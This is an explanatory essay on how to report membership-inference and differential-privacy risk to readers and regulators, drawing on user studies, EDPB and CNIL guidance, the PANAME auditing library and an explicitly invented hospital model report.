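Nanayakkara and colleagues assume that the manager picks whichever answer fits the report better, which makes his two kinds of error equally common. The two numbers therefore always add up to 100, and the second is also his success rate. The experiment shows that comparing taking part with staying out helps people, but it does not show that two error rates are more useful than a success rate when the error rates differ widely, as they do for an attack that wrongly flags 1% of non-members and misses 80% of members.

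### When the number does not sink in

A success rate on its own did poorly in an earlier experiment. In *Am I Private and If So, how Many?*, Franzen, Nuñez von Voigt and colleagues (2022) tested 343 US crowd workers with a story about a ride-sharing app that passes trip data to a local authority. Six notifications gave the risk as a number, in formats recommended in research on medical risk. One warned that at most 52% of statistics would reveal whether the user had visited a location, and another gave the same risk as 26 out of 50. A seventh described differential privacy without a number.

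Under pure differential privacy with an epsilon of 0.1, an attacker guessing who is in the data can be right at most 52% of the time when members and non-members are equally common, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Someone who doesn't know the coin-toss rate could easily conclude that more than half of all published statistics would expose them.

Participants answered an average of 1.74 out of four true-or-false questions correctly, fewer than the 2 expected from guessing. No format led to significantly better scores than the notification without a number. People were most confident with that notification, rating their own understanding 5.6 out of 7 on average, although their answers were no better. People with poor number skills seemed to overestimate their understanding of several notifications, but this pattern was statistically significant for only one format.

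The questions were about how differential privacy works, for example whether sharing no data removes all risk. None were about how large the risk was, so the experiment can't show whether people understood the number.

In a later study, *Communicating the Privacy-Utility Trade-off*, Franzen, Müller-Birn and Wegwarth (2024) asked 378 people to decide whether to donate their trip data from a fictional car-sharing service. Because people had reacted pessimistically to a risk of 53%, the researchers assumed that an attacker started with a 20% chance of guessing correctly. The donation raised this to 22%. Some participants read the figure in text, while others saw an icon array, could explore the risk with a slider, or had both. One group saw no figure.

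When the researchers later asked participants for the risk, the average answer was between 48% and 53% in every group. People who had seen the figure of 22% were no closer on average than people who had seen no figure. Only participants with good number skills benefited from the slider. Those with fairly good skills who saw only the icon array gave answers averaging around 80%, and they may have been reporting the chance of *not* being exposed.

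This seems to contradict the success of icons in the survey about the manager. The results may differ because respondents in that survey could look back at the explanation while answering, whereas the trip-data study tested what people remembered or could work out. The questions also differed, and saying which of two risks is larger is easier than recalling one of them.

The combination of slider and icons was the only version in which people's decisions matched how much they cared about privacy. The predicted chance of donating fell from 99% for the least concerned participants to 36% for the most concerned. Donation rates were similar in all groups, at 63% to 72%, so stating the risk did not put people off. An explanation may help people make a decision that suits them even if they forget the number, though the evidence for this comes from one group of 71 people.

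### Counting people instead of probabilities

Technical education does not solve the problem. In *From Theory to Comprehension*, Nuñez von Voigt, Mehner and Tschorsch (2024) analysed answers from 90 students in Berlin, 66 of them in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Each student read about a school database on drug use with two kinds of protection. One was differential privacy, which the researchers explained through its definition, as a percentage risk, or through randomised response. The other was k-anonymity, which makes each person's details in a dataset identical to those of at least k − 1 others. If k is 4, an attacker who finds the right group has a one-in-four chance of picking the right person.

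The students scored 0.73 to 0.77 on k-anonymity and 0.43 to 0.51 on differential privacy, on a scale from 0 to 1 where guessing gives 0.5. Differential privacy felt almost as easy as k-anonymity when it was explained through randomised response, with ratings of 0.65 and 0.70, but the students who read that explanation scored only 0.50 on the test. The researchers acknowledge that the questions may have been easier for k-anonymity. Most of the 249 people who began the survey dropped out, and those who stayed were probably more motivated than the average reader.

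Readers can misunderstand a risk estimate even when it is given as a number of people. Krsek, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Informed Self-Disclosure*, showed 44 Reddit users comic strips about someone who wants to post anonymously and consults a tool that estimates how many people fit the details in the post. In 98 of the 132 reflections participants wrote on what happened next, the character became more aware of the risk. But seven participants misread the estimate. One took a result of 20 people to mean a one-in-20 chance of being identified, and imagined the character feeling relieved. Another read a result of 100 people as a 100% match, and a third read it as the highest possible risk score.

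The one-in-20 reading is right for a stranger choosing at random among the 20 people, but an ex-partner or employer knows much more and could do better. The most common complaint, in 83 reflections, was that the tool did not explain its results well enough, including how an attacker could use the details. In 25 reflections, the character reacted with extreme self-censorship, such as not posting or leaving the platform. These were stories about invented people, so the counts are not a basis for predicting behaviour, but they suggest that readers shown only "20" or "100" may supply their own meaning. Krsek and colleagues recommend writing that the details "could narrow your identity down to 20 people" and adding how serious that is.

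Metaphors are not a reliable substitute for the numbers either. *We Need a Standard* (2025), which develops a privacy label for differential privacy, cites research showing that metaphors improve understanding but can also mislead. Nanayakkara and colleagues add that comparing noise to blurring a photograph conveys that more noise gives more privacy, but not what a particular epsilon means.

### Why 1% sounds like 99%

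Many readers take a false-positive rate of 1% to mean that a flagged person is 99% certain to be a member. Doctors make the same mistake with medical tests. In *Interpretation by Physicians of Clinical Laboratory Results* (1978), Casscells, Schoenberger and Graboys described a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test with a false-positive rate of 5%, then asked 60 doctors and medical students how likely it was that someone with a positive result had the disease. The answer is about 2%, but only 11 gave it, and 27 said 95%.

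As with a membership flag, the answer depends on how common the condition is. In the earlier example, with 100 members among 100,000 people, only 2% of the people the attack flagged were members, even though its false-positive rate was 1%.

People with training in statistics can still misread error rates. In *Misinterpretations of Significance*, Haller and Krauss (2002) showed psychologists and students at German universities a result with a p-value of 0.01 and six statements about it, all false. One was that the 1% was the probability of being wrong in rejecting the null hypothesis. Every student accepted at least one of the statements, as did 80% of the people who taught research methods. A significance level is the false-positive rate of a statistical test, so an official who has taken a statistics course may also misread a published false-positive rate.

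Natural frequencies make this mistake less likely. They count the people in each group within one whole population, so the numbers already include the base rate. *Helping Doctors and Patients Make Sense of Health Statistics* (Gigerenzer, Gaissmaier and colleagues, 2007) reports that 21% of 160 gynaecologists correctly judged what a positive mammogram meant when given percentages. After a training session on turning percentages into natural frequencies, 87% did. The improvement came from the training as well as the format, so a single sentence in a privacy report would probably achieve less.

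None of the experiments on differential privacy tested natural frequencies. Franzen and colleagues deliberately left them out because natural frequencies combine two variables, which did not suit the goal of explaining differential privacy. The survey about the manager used chances out of 100, which look similar but are not natural frequencies because they treat the two cases separately and leave out the base rate.

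That survey could not have detected the misreading, because subtracting the false-positive rate from 100% gives the right answer in its scenario. The manager starts with a 50% belief that the respondent will answer "no", and his two error rates are equal. With a false-positive rate of 39%, subtraction gives 61%, which is how certain the manager should be when the report points to a "no". Subtraction gives the wrong answer only when the base rate isn't 50% or the two error rates differ, as is usually the case in membership inference.

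Cyffers (2025), in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*, accepts that most people struggle to interpret true-positive and true-negative rates when they have to account for how common each group is, but she argues that this doesn't count against a measure. Experts often do such calculations for the final user, and nobody has abandoned accuracy as a measure because laypeople misjudge it. This defence is reasonable if the reader is a regulator with statisticians on staff, but a data subject reading a company's privacy notice has nobody to do the calculation.

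### Labels that change places

The terms "Type I error" and "Type II error" can also mislead, because their meaning depends on the null hypothesis and authors choose different ones. If the null hypothesis is that the record was *not* in the training data, a Type I error is a non-member wrongly flagged as a member. Cyffers uses the opposite null hypothesis, that the record *was* in the training data, so her Type I error is a missed member.

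Dong and colleagues also treat the person's presence as the null hypothesis. But de Fondeville treats a positive result as evidence that the person is a member, so membership is the alternative. He defines the hypotheses generally, with the procedure using dataset D under the null and D′ under the alternative, and readers have to work out which dataset includes the person. *Empirical Auditing of Edge-Private Graph Generators* (2026), which audits programs that produce artificial networks, reverses the letters, so its null hypothesis is that the output came from G′.

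A differential privacy guarantee is the same whichever hypothesis is the null. *Augmented Shuffle Differential Privacy Protocols for Large-Domain Categorical and Key-Value Data* (2025) states the guarantee as two limits on the Type I and Type II errors, and swapping the two errors turns each limit into the other.

Confusing the two error types matters when reporting an actual attack, because its result is not symmetrical. The attack in the worked example wrongly flags 1% of non-members and misses 80% of members. An author who follows Cyffers would report a Type I error of 80% and a Type II error of 1%. A reader who assumes the other null hypothesis would conclude that the attack flags 80% of non-members and misses only 1% of members. If half the people tested were members, 95% of the real attack's flags would be correct, compared with 55% for the attack the reader has in mind. Both readings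 give a success rate of 59.5% and a smallest compatible epsilon of about 3, so the reader could not detect the mistake from either figure.

The only safe way to describe an error is to identify the people it affects, for example "people who were not in the training data but whom the attack flagged". Replacing "Type I error" with "false positive" is not enough, because Cyffers also calls her Type I errors false positives.

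### One result in five wordings

The table describes the same attack in five ways. No study has compared these wordings, so the problems listed are inferences from evidence on similar wordings.

| Wording | Likely problem |
|---|---|
| The attack was right 59.5% of the time. | Readers may not know that guessing gives 50%, and may think that the attack exposes 59.5% of people. |
| The attack had a Type I error of 1% and a Type II error of 80%. | The labels can change places, and 1% invites the conclusion that a flag is 99% certain. |
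| The attack flagged members 20 times as often as non-members. | Readers learn neither how many members it found nor how far to trust a flag. |
| Of 1,000 people whose records were in the training data, the attack flagged 200. Of 1,000 people whose records were not, it flagged 10. | Readers may still assume that 200 out of every 210 flags are right, whoever the attacker tests. |
| If someone tested 100,000 people, 100 of whom were in the training data, the attack would flag 1,019 people. Only 20 of them would have been in the data, and it would miss the other 80. | The result depends on the population that the writer chose. |

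The fourth wording is closest to the format that worked best in the survey about the manager, since it shows the two situations side by side as counts. It uses the same denominator for both, as recommended in the medical research that Franzen and colleagues review. According to that research, readers also misjudge risks with 1 as the numerator, which is a reason to write "10 of 1,000" instead of "1 of 100". The problem is worse at the very low false-positive rates that matter most to a selective attacker. Readers are known to have trouble with percentages below 1%, so a rate of 0.1% is probably better written as "10 of 10,000", with the detection rate also out of 10,000.

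Readers can learn directly how far to trust a flag only from the fifth wording. A writer can show that this depends on the population by adding a second case, such as a test in which half the people are members and 200 of 210 flags are right. The fourth wording followed by both cases would take four or five sentences, which is long for a privacy notice but not for a report to a regulator.

An attack's error rates are averages over a group, so none of these wordings should speak of "your" risk. Nanayakkara and colleagues could address respondents as "you" because their numbers described what might happen to one particular person. A guarantee of differential privacy also applies to each person. If a developer has a guarantee with an epsilon of 1, they can say that at most 27 of 1,000 possible models would lead an attacker to flag you if your record was in the data, compared with 10 of 1,000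 if it was not. The words "at most" are essential in that statement.

Non-experts also need to see the strength of a guarantee as a number. *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (2025) suggests telling non-technical readers that an adversary's beliefs about their presence in the data "can change by only a set, pre-determined amount". This wording is easy to read and avoids the swapped labels, but it is equally true for an epsilon of 1 and an epsilon of 8. In the survey about the manager, people became less willing to share as the protection weakened, so the wording omits information that affects their decisions.

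A fair test of the five wordings would need an attack with very different error rates and a population with few members. Readers would have to estimate how likely it is that a flagged person was in the training data. The readers should include officials, whom none of these privacy experiments studied separately.

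## A report written in error rates, and how a regulator could use it

Developers in Europe already have a reason to report privacy risk clearly. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data but not anonymous information, so a developer has far fewer duties if its model counts as anonymous. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data-protection authorities, set out the test for anonymity in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). For any data subject, the likelihood of extracting personal data directly from the model and the likelihood of obtaining it through queries must both be "insignificant". Authorities have to consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

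The words "for any data subject" set a demanding standard, because a low average risk is not enough if a few people remain exposed. Jambert and De Cicco, of the Board's secretariat, say in a slide presentation, *The EDPB Consistency Opinion 28/2024 on AI models* (2025), that a model can be anonymous if extraction is "very unlikely", and that the bar is high.

The EDPB says developers should test their models against membership inference, as well as attacks that extract training text or reconstruct records. It treats a passed test as evidence of resistance to that attack only. Ideally, the documentation should show authorities who tested the model, when, how and how thoroughly, and what the results were. If authorities cannot confirm from the documentation that the protection works, they may conclude that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

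France's data-protection authority, the CNIL, has turned the opinion into a procedure for developers. Under the CNIL's *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026), a developer first looks for warning signs, such as rare or duplicated records, or fine-tuning on personal data. In most cases the developer must then attack its own model, starting with the easiest attacks. The CNIL warns that resistance to one technique is no evidence of resistance to another, and it recommends repeating the analysis as attacks improve.

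In one of the CNIL's examples, a hospital fine-tunes a language model on medical reports, and simple queries extract some of the public pretraining text. The hospital may stop testing there, provided it assumes that the medical reports are just as easy to extract, or try harder attacks to find out whether the reports are better protected than the public text.

The CNIL also considers the case where a model is not anonymous but outsiders can reach it only through a restricted system. Use of that system may fall outside the GDPR if attacks on it show that the risk is insignificant. A hospital could therefore get a different legal answer for an API than for open weights, and it would need to test each separately.

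### The PANAME library

Many organisations lack the expertise to run these attacks. According to the CNIL's *PANAME* (2025), the research is scattered, much of the code is unsuitable for industry, and the tests have no common framework. The CNIL therefore began an 18-month project in June 2025 to build a shared software library, PANAME (Privacy Auditing of AI Models). Its partners are the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the government's digital-regulation unit PEReN, and a research project led by the computer-science institute Inria.

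In early 2026 the partners looked for volunteers to test the library, with the tests to start at a workshop on 13 April. On the application form in the CNIL's *Appel à manifestation d’intérêt (AMI)* (2026), applicants state whether the library could read only a model's outputs or also its internal values, and whether they could supply the comparison models that some of the strongest attacks require. Participants had to make sure that no decision about an individual was based on the results.

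The partners published the first version of PANAME on 7 December 2026, as Lausson (2026) reports in *C'est quoi PANAME, ce nouvel outil français qui attaque les IA*. About thirty companies had tried it by then, according to Data Governance Signal's *CNIL, Inria, PEReN and ANSSI release PANAME, an open-source library*. The library connects to a model, sets up the data, runs the attacks, calculates risk measures and generates a report. Data Governance Signal gives no error rates from the trials, so it is unclear how the companies' models fared. The partners caution that a clean result cannot rule out leaks.

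### What a numerical threshold would have to specify

Neither the EDPB nor the CNIL sets a maximum error rate. Both want a case-by-case assessment that considers the data, the cost of an attack, the available technology and who can access the model. A fixed limit would be hard to reconcile with this approach and easy to get wrong.

A model could meet a 55% limit on the attack success rate, for example, even if an attack identified a tenth of the members with certainty. No model could meet a limit on detection alone, since an attack that flags everybody detects every member.

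A usable rule might require that an attacker who has the model's weights and a copy of a patient's notes detect fewer than 1% of patients at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The regulator would also have to name the attacks and keep the list up to date, or developers could pass by choosing a weak attack. It would have to specify which non-members to use, and whether the limit applies to the average patient or to every group of patients.

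The rule would also need a confidence level. To show with 95% confidence that a false-positive rate is no higher than 0.1%, a hospital would need to test about 3,000 held-out patients and have none flagged. A small clinic could not meet that standard, however well its model protected people.

None of this settles whether 1% is low enough. In a training set of 10,000 patients, it means up to 100 people. De Fondeville calls the acceptable level of risk a socio-political decision that depends on the data and on who receives the results. For models with a mathematical guarantee, he suggests choosing a false-positive rate and then adding enough noise to keep the detection rate below a limit, such as 80%. An 80% limit is very lenient for medical data. At a false-positive rate of 1%, Gaussian noise would meet it with a mu of about 3.2, and Dong and colleagues consider even a mu of 3 to give almost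 no privacy.

### What specialists want developers to disclose

For *We Need a Standard*, Onyinye Dibia and four colleagues interviewed 12 specialists in differential privacy in 2024 about what a public privacy label should contain. Eight stressed epsilon, and eight stressed the privacy unit. Seven of the 12 thought people often overlook the unit. One said that companies sometimes claim to protect users when they actually protect devices, and that having to state the unit would make them think about it.

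The specialists did not agree on a safe epsilon. Five considered values of 4 or below to be common or ideal, others accepted 10, and one accepted 20 for complex data. A regulator could not derive a threshold from these answers.

Only two of them discussed in detail who needs the results of actual attacks. Both thought these results were very important for the public as well as for technical readers, and found attacks more concrete than abstract guarantees. One recommended publishing percentiles and extremes, because an average may not reflect what happens to an individual. The other worried about "privacy theater", since tests often measure the average case and can understate the worst case. The same person added that when a guarantee is so weak that it is almost trivial, only an attack can show that the protection does anything useful.

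The same interviewee said that policymakers and privacy professionals should see a guarantee expressed as Type I and Type II errors, but that the general public should not. No other interviewee said who should see one. One person's opinion is weak evidence for giving regulators error rates, and Dibia's team call for further research with legal and regulatory experts.

The paper also confuses these terms. It describes values from 0.1 to 0.3 as strong for "Power (Type 2 error)", although power is one minus the Type II error rate. The attacker detects 10% to 30% of members if the values are power, but 70% to 90% if they are Type II error rates, which would mean poor protection.

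NIST SP 800-226, the US standards institute's guidelines for evaluating differential privacy, covers the same subject. Its first author, Joseph Near, also worked on the interview study, so the two are not independent. OpenDP, a project that develops differential-privacy software, praises the initial public draft for its terminology and its account of different threats, but says it gives no explicit guidance on choosing a privacy budget (how large an epsilon to allow).

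### A report for an invented hospital model

Everything in the following report is invented. Northmere Hospitals wants to publish a language model that drafts clinical letters. It fine-tuned the model on the notes of patients who attended its addiction clinics, including their notes from other departments.

| Northmere letter model (invented) | Privacy test, November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Proposed release | Downloadable weights |
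| Training data | All hospital notes of 35,000 addiction-clinic patients. Northmere held out another 15,000 such patients at random before training. |
| What a match reveals | The patient attended an addiction clinic. |
| Unit tested | One patient, with all the notes the attacker holds |
| Attacker's access | The weights, the public base model, and exact copies of the patient's notes from other departments |
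| Attack | EZ-MIA, averaged over each patient's notes. Northmere set the threshold on 5,000 held-out patients and used the other 10,000 for the test. |
| False positives | Of 10,000 patients outside the training data, the attack flagged 20 (0.2%; 95% confidence limits 0.12% and 0.31%). |
| False negatives | Of 10,000 patients in the training data, it missed 9,700 (97%; limits 96.6% and 97.3%) and detected 300. |
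| Most exposed group | Among patients with ten or more notes, it detected 150 of 1,000 in the training data (15%; limits 12.8% and 17.4%) and flagged 2 of 1,000 outside it. |
| Trust in a match | If half the people tested are in the training data, 94% of matches are right. If 100 in 100,000 are, 3 of 203 matches are right, or 1.5%. |
| Proven upper limit | The guarantee is a mu of 0.5 for adding or removing one note (epsilon 2 at a delta of 10⁻⁵). At a false-positive rate of 0.2%, no attack can detect more than 0.9% of patients with one note, 19% with four or 98% with ten. |
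| Extraction | Given 50 tokens of a note and 100 attempts, the model reproduced the next 50 tokens for 14 of 10,000 training notes and 12 of 10,000 held-out notes. All 26 passages were standard wording without personal details. |
| Not tested | Attackers with incomplete notes, guesses about a diagnosis, newer attacks, and people who never attended an addiction clinic, whose false-positive rate may differ |

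### The mistake each line prevents

The report should state the proposed release and the attacker's access together. Otherwise, a release board might approve open weights based on a test in which the attacker saw only text. The access line also includes what the attacker already holds, because that determines whether a match matters. An employer who has a note about a patient's broken wrist, with no mention of addiction, learns something new from a match. If he already had a letter from the addiction clinic, he would learn nothing new about the patient's health.

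Without knowing what a match reveals, a reader might dismiss membership as harmless, as it often is for a web crawl. The reader can tell from the line on training data that the two groups of patients differ only in membership.

Stating the unit keeps readers from confusing patients with notes, and naming the attack keeps them from making misleading comparisons with results from an older, weaker method. The same line shows that Northmere did not use the test patients to choose the threshold.

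The two error lines describe the people concerned, so a reader cannot confuse one error with the other. The confidence limits discourage readers from ranking hospitals on differences that could be due to chance. For example, if another hospital's test produced 12 false positives in 10,000, that would not show that its rate was lower than Northmere's.

Northmere's average detection rate of 3% hides large differences in risk between patients. The attack detected 15% of the tested members with ten or more notes, but only 1.7% of the others. Patients with ten or more notes were a tenth of the members tested and half of those detected. The EDPB's standard applies to any data subject, so a regulator who saw only the average would be applying the wrong test.

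If the report left out the line on how far to trust a match, many readers would assume that a match is 99.8% certain to be correct. That figure is far too high for anyone who runs a long list of names through the model.

Reporting the proven limit keeps readers from mistaking 3% for the most any attacker could achieve. The limit is reassuring for patients with one note, but it hardly restricts an attack on patients with ten.

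The test reported in the extraction line found no sign that the model recites patients' notes from its training data, since it reproduced almost as many passages from notes it never trained on as from its training notes. Without this line, a reader told that someone can identify patients may imagine the model reciting their notes.

The last line prevents a reader from taking a missing result as evidence of no risk. The most important group it lists is people who never attended an addiction clinic, since they would make up nearly all of a long list of names. If their false-positive rate were 0.01% instead of 0.2%, the attack would wrongly flag about 10 of them instead of 200, and 23% of matches would be correct instead of 1.5%.

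### The same results as a single number

Northmere could instead have published one sentence: "A membership-inference attack on the model was right 51.4% of the time." This is accurate, since the attack correctly classified 300 members and 9,980 non-members out of 20,000 patients.

A release board member who knows that guessing is right 50% of the time would probably conclude that the attack barely works and vote to publish the weights. Anyone could then use them to look for the patients with the longest histories. A patient who doesn't know this baseline might make the opposite mistake, thinking that the model exposes half of all patients, and stay away from a clinic she needs.

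The other short version is "Northmere trained the model with differential privacy at an epsilon of 2 and a delta of 10⁻⁵." An official might compare this epsilon with the 4 that several specialists consider ideal and accept that the model is anonymous. He would be even more reassured if he worked out that, at a false-positive rate of 0.2%, an epsilon of 2 limits detection to about 1.5%.

Yet the attack detected 3% of patients, and 15% of those with ten or more notes. Northmere's software works correctly. The 1.5% limit applies to each note rather than each patient, but the sentence doesn't say so.

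The missing unit could also lead the official to prefer the wrong hospital. Suppose a second hospital reports an epsilon of 6 at the same delta, but its guarantee covers everything one patient contributed. Northmere would rank first on epsilon alone. If both hospitals used Gaussian noise, the second hospital's guarantee has a mu of 1.31 for every patient. Northmere's guarantee is stronger for patients with one or two notes and weaker for everyone with three or more. For a patient with ten notes, the highest possible detection rate at a false-positive rate of 0.2% is 98% at Northmere and about 6% at the second hospital.

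Neither sentence mentions extraction, so a patient who mainly fears that the model will repeat what she told her doctor could not learn from them that the test found no case of this.

### What a regulator could do with the full report

An official with the full report could reject the claim that the published weights would be anonymous. A detection rate of 15% in one group is hard to call insignificant, particularly when an attacker who has chosen a target well would be right about most matches. Better attacks might find more of these patients, and the guarantee would not prevent that.

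If the claim were rejected, Northmere could continue the project by retraining the model with the patient as the privacy unit. A mu of 0.5 per patient would lower the limit to 0.9% for every patient, however many notes they have, but it would require more noise and might make the letters worse. The official could also ask how much accuracy the hospital would lose, since a privacy report does not show this.

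Alternatively, Northmere could keep the weights and let doctors use the model through a restricted system. That might satisfy the CNIL's conditions, but the figures in the report are for an attacker who has the weights. The hospital would have to repeat the test on the restricted system, with the access its users would have. If it instead accepted that the GDPR applies, it could still use the model, but would need a legal basis and would have to respect patients' rights.

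Before any of this, the official could send the report back because it lacks the test on people who never attended an addiction clinic. Northmere could run that test in an afternoon with notes it already has. The official could not tell from a success rate alone that the test was missing.

### Too long for a patient

One objection is that hardly any patients will read thirteen lines of figures. In the study of trip data described earlier, people could not remember even one percentage. More detail may also give a false impression of openness, since a hospital can publish everything without helping its patients understand any more than they did before.

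Dibia's team proposed a label with two layers to the specialists they interviewed. The first would give the public a short summary, and a link would lead technical readers to the rest. All 12 supported the idea of layers, though two wanted a third in between for readers with some technical knowledge. For Northmere, the first layer might read:

> Someone who has this model and a patient's ordinary hospital notes may be able to tell that the patient attended an addiction clinic. In our test, a method for doing this correctly picked out 300 of 10,000 patients whose notes we had used to train the model. It also wrongly picked out 20 of 10,000 whose notes we had not used. The risk is higher for patients with many notes, of whom the method picked out 150 of 1,000. Better methods may find more people. We did not find the model repeating private details from anyone's notes.

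The summary keeps both error rates and the most exposed group. It leaves out epsilon, which most of the specialists who expressed a view would have put in the first layer. A patient can do little with an epsilon of 2, and here it would mislead her. The summary also leaves out the precision at different base rates, so a patient may overestimate how much an employer should believe a match. Adding those precision figures would take two more sentences.

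Dibia's team have not yet tested their label on users, so we don't know whether patients would understand such a summary. Other privacy labels have had mixed results. *We Need a Standard* cites studies in which Apple's labels for iPhone apps were hard to find and sometimes misleading. Most people will read only the first layer, so a developer who wanted to hide a problem would put it in the second. A regulator could guard against this by deciding which lines must appear in the first layer. For Northmere, those should include the line on patients with ten or more notes.
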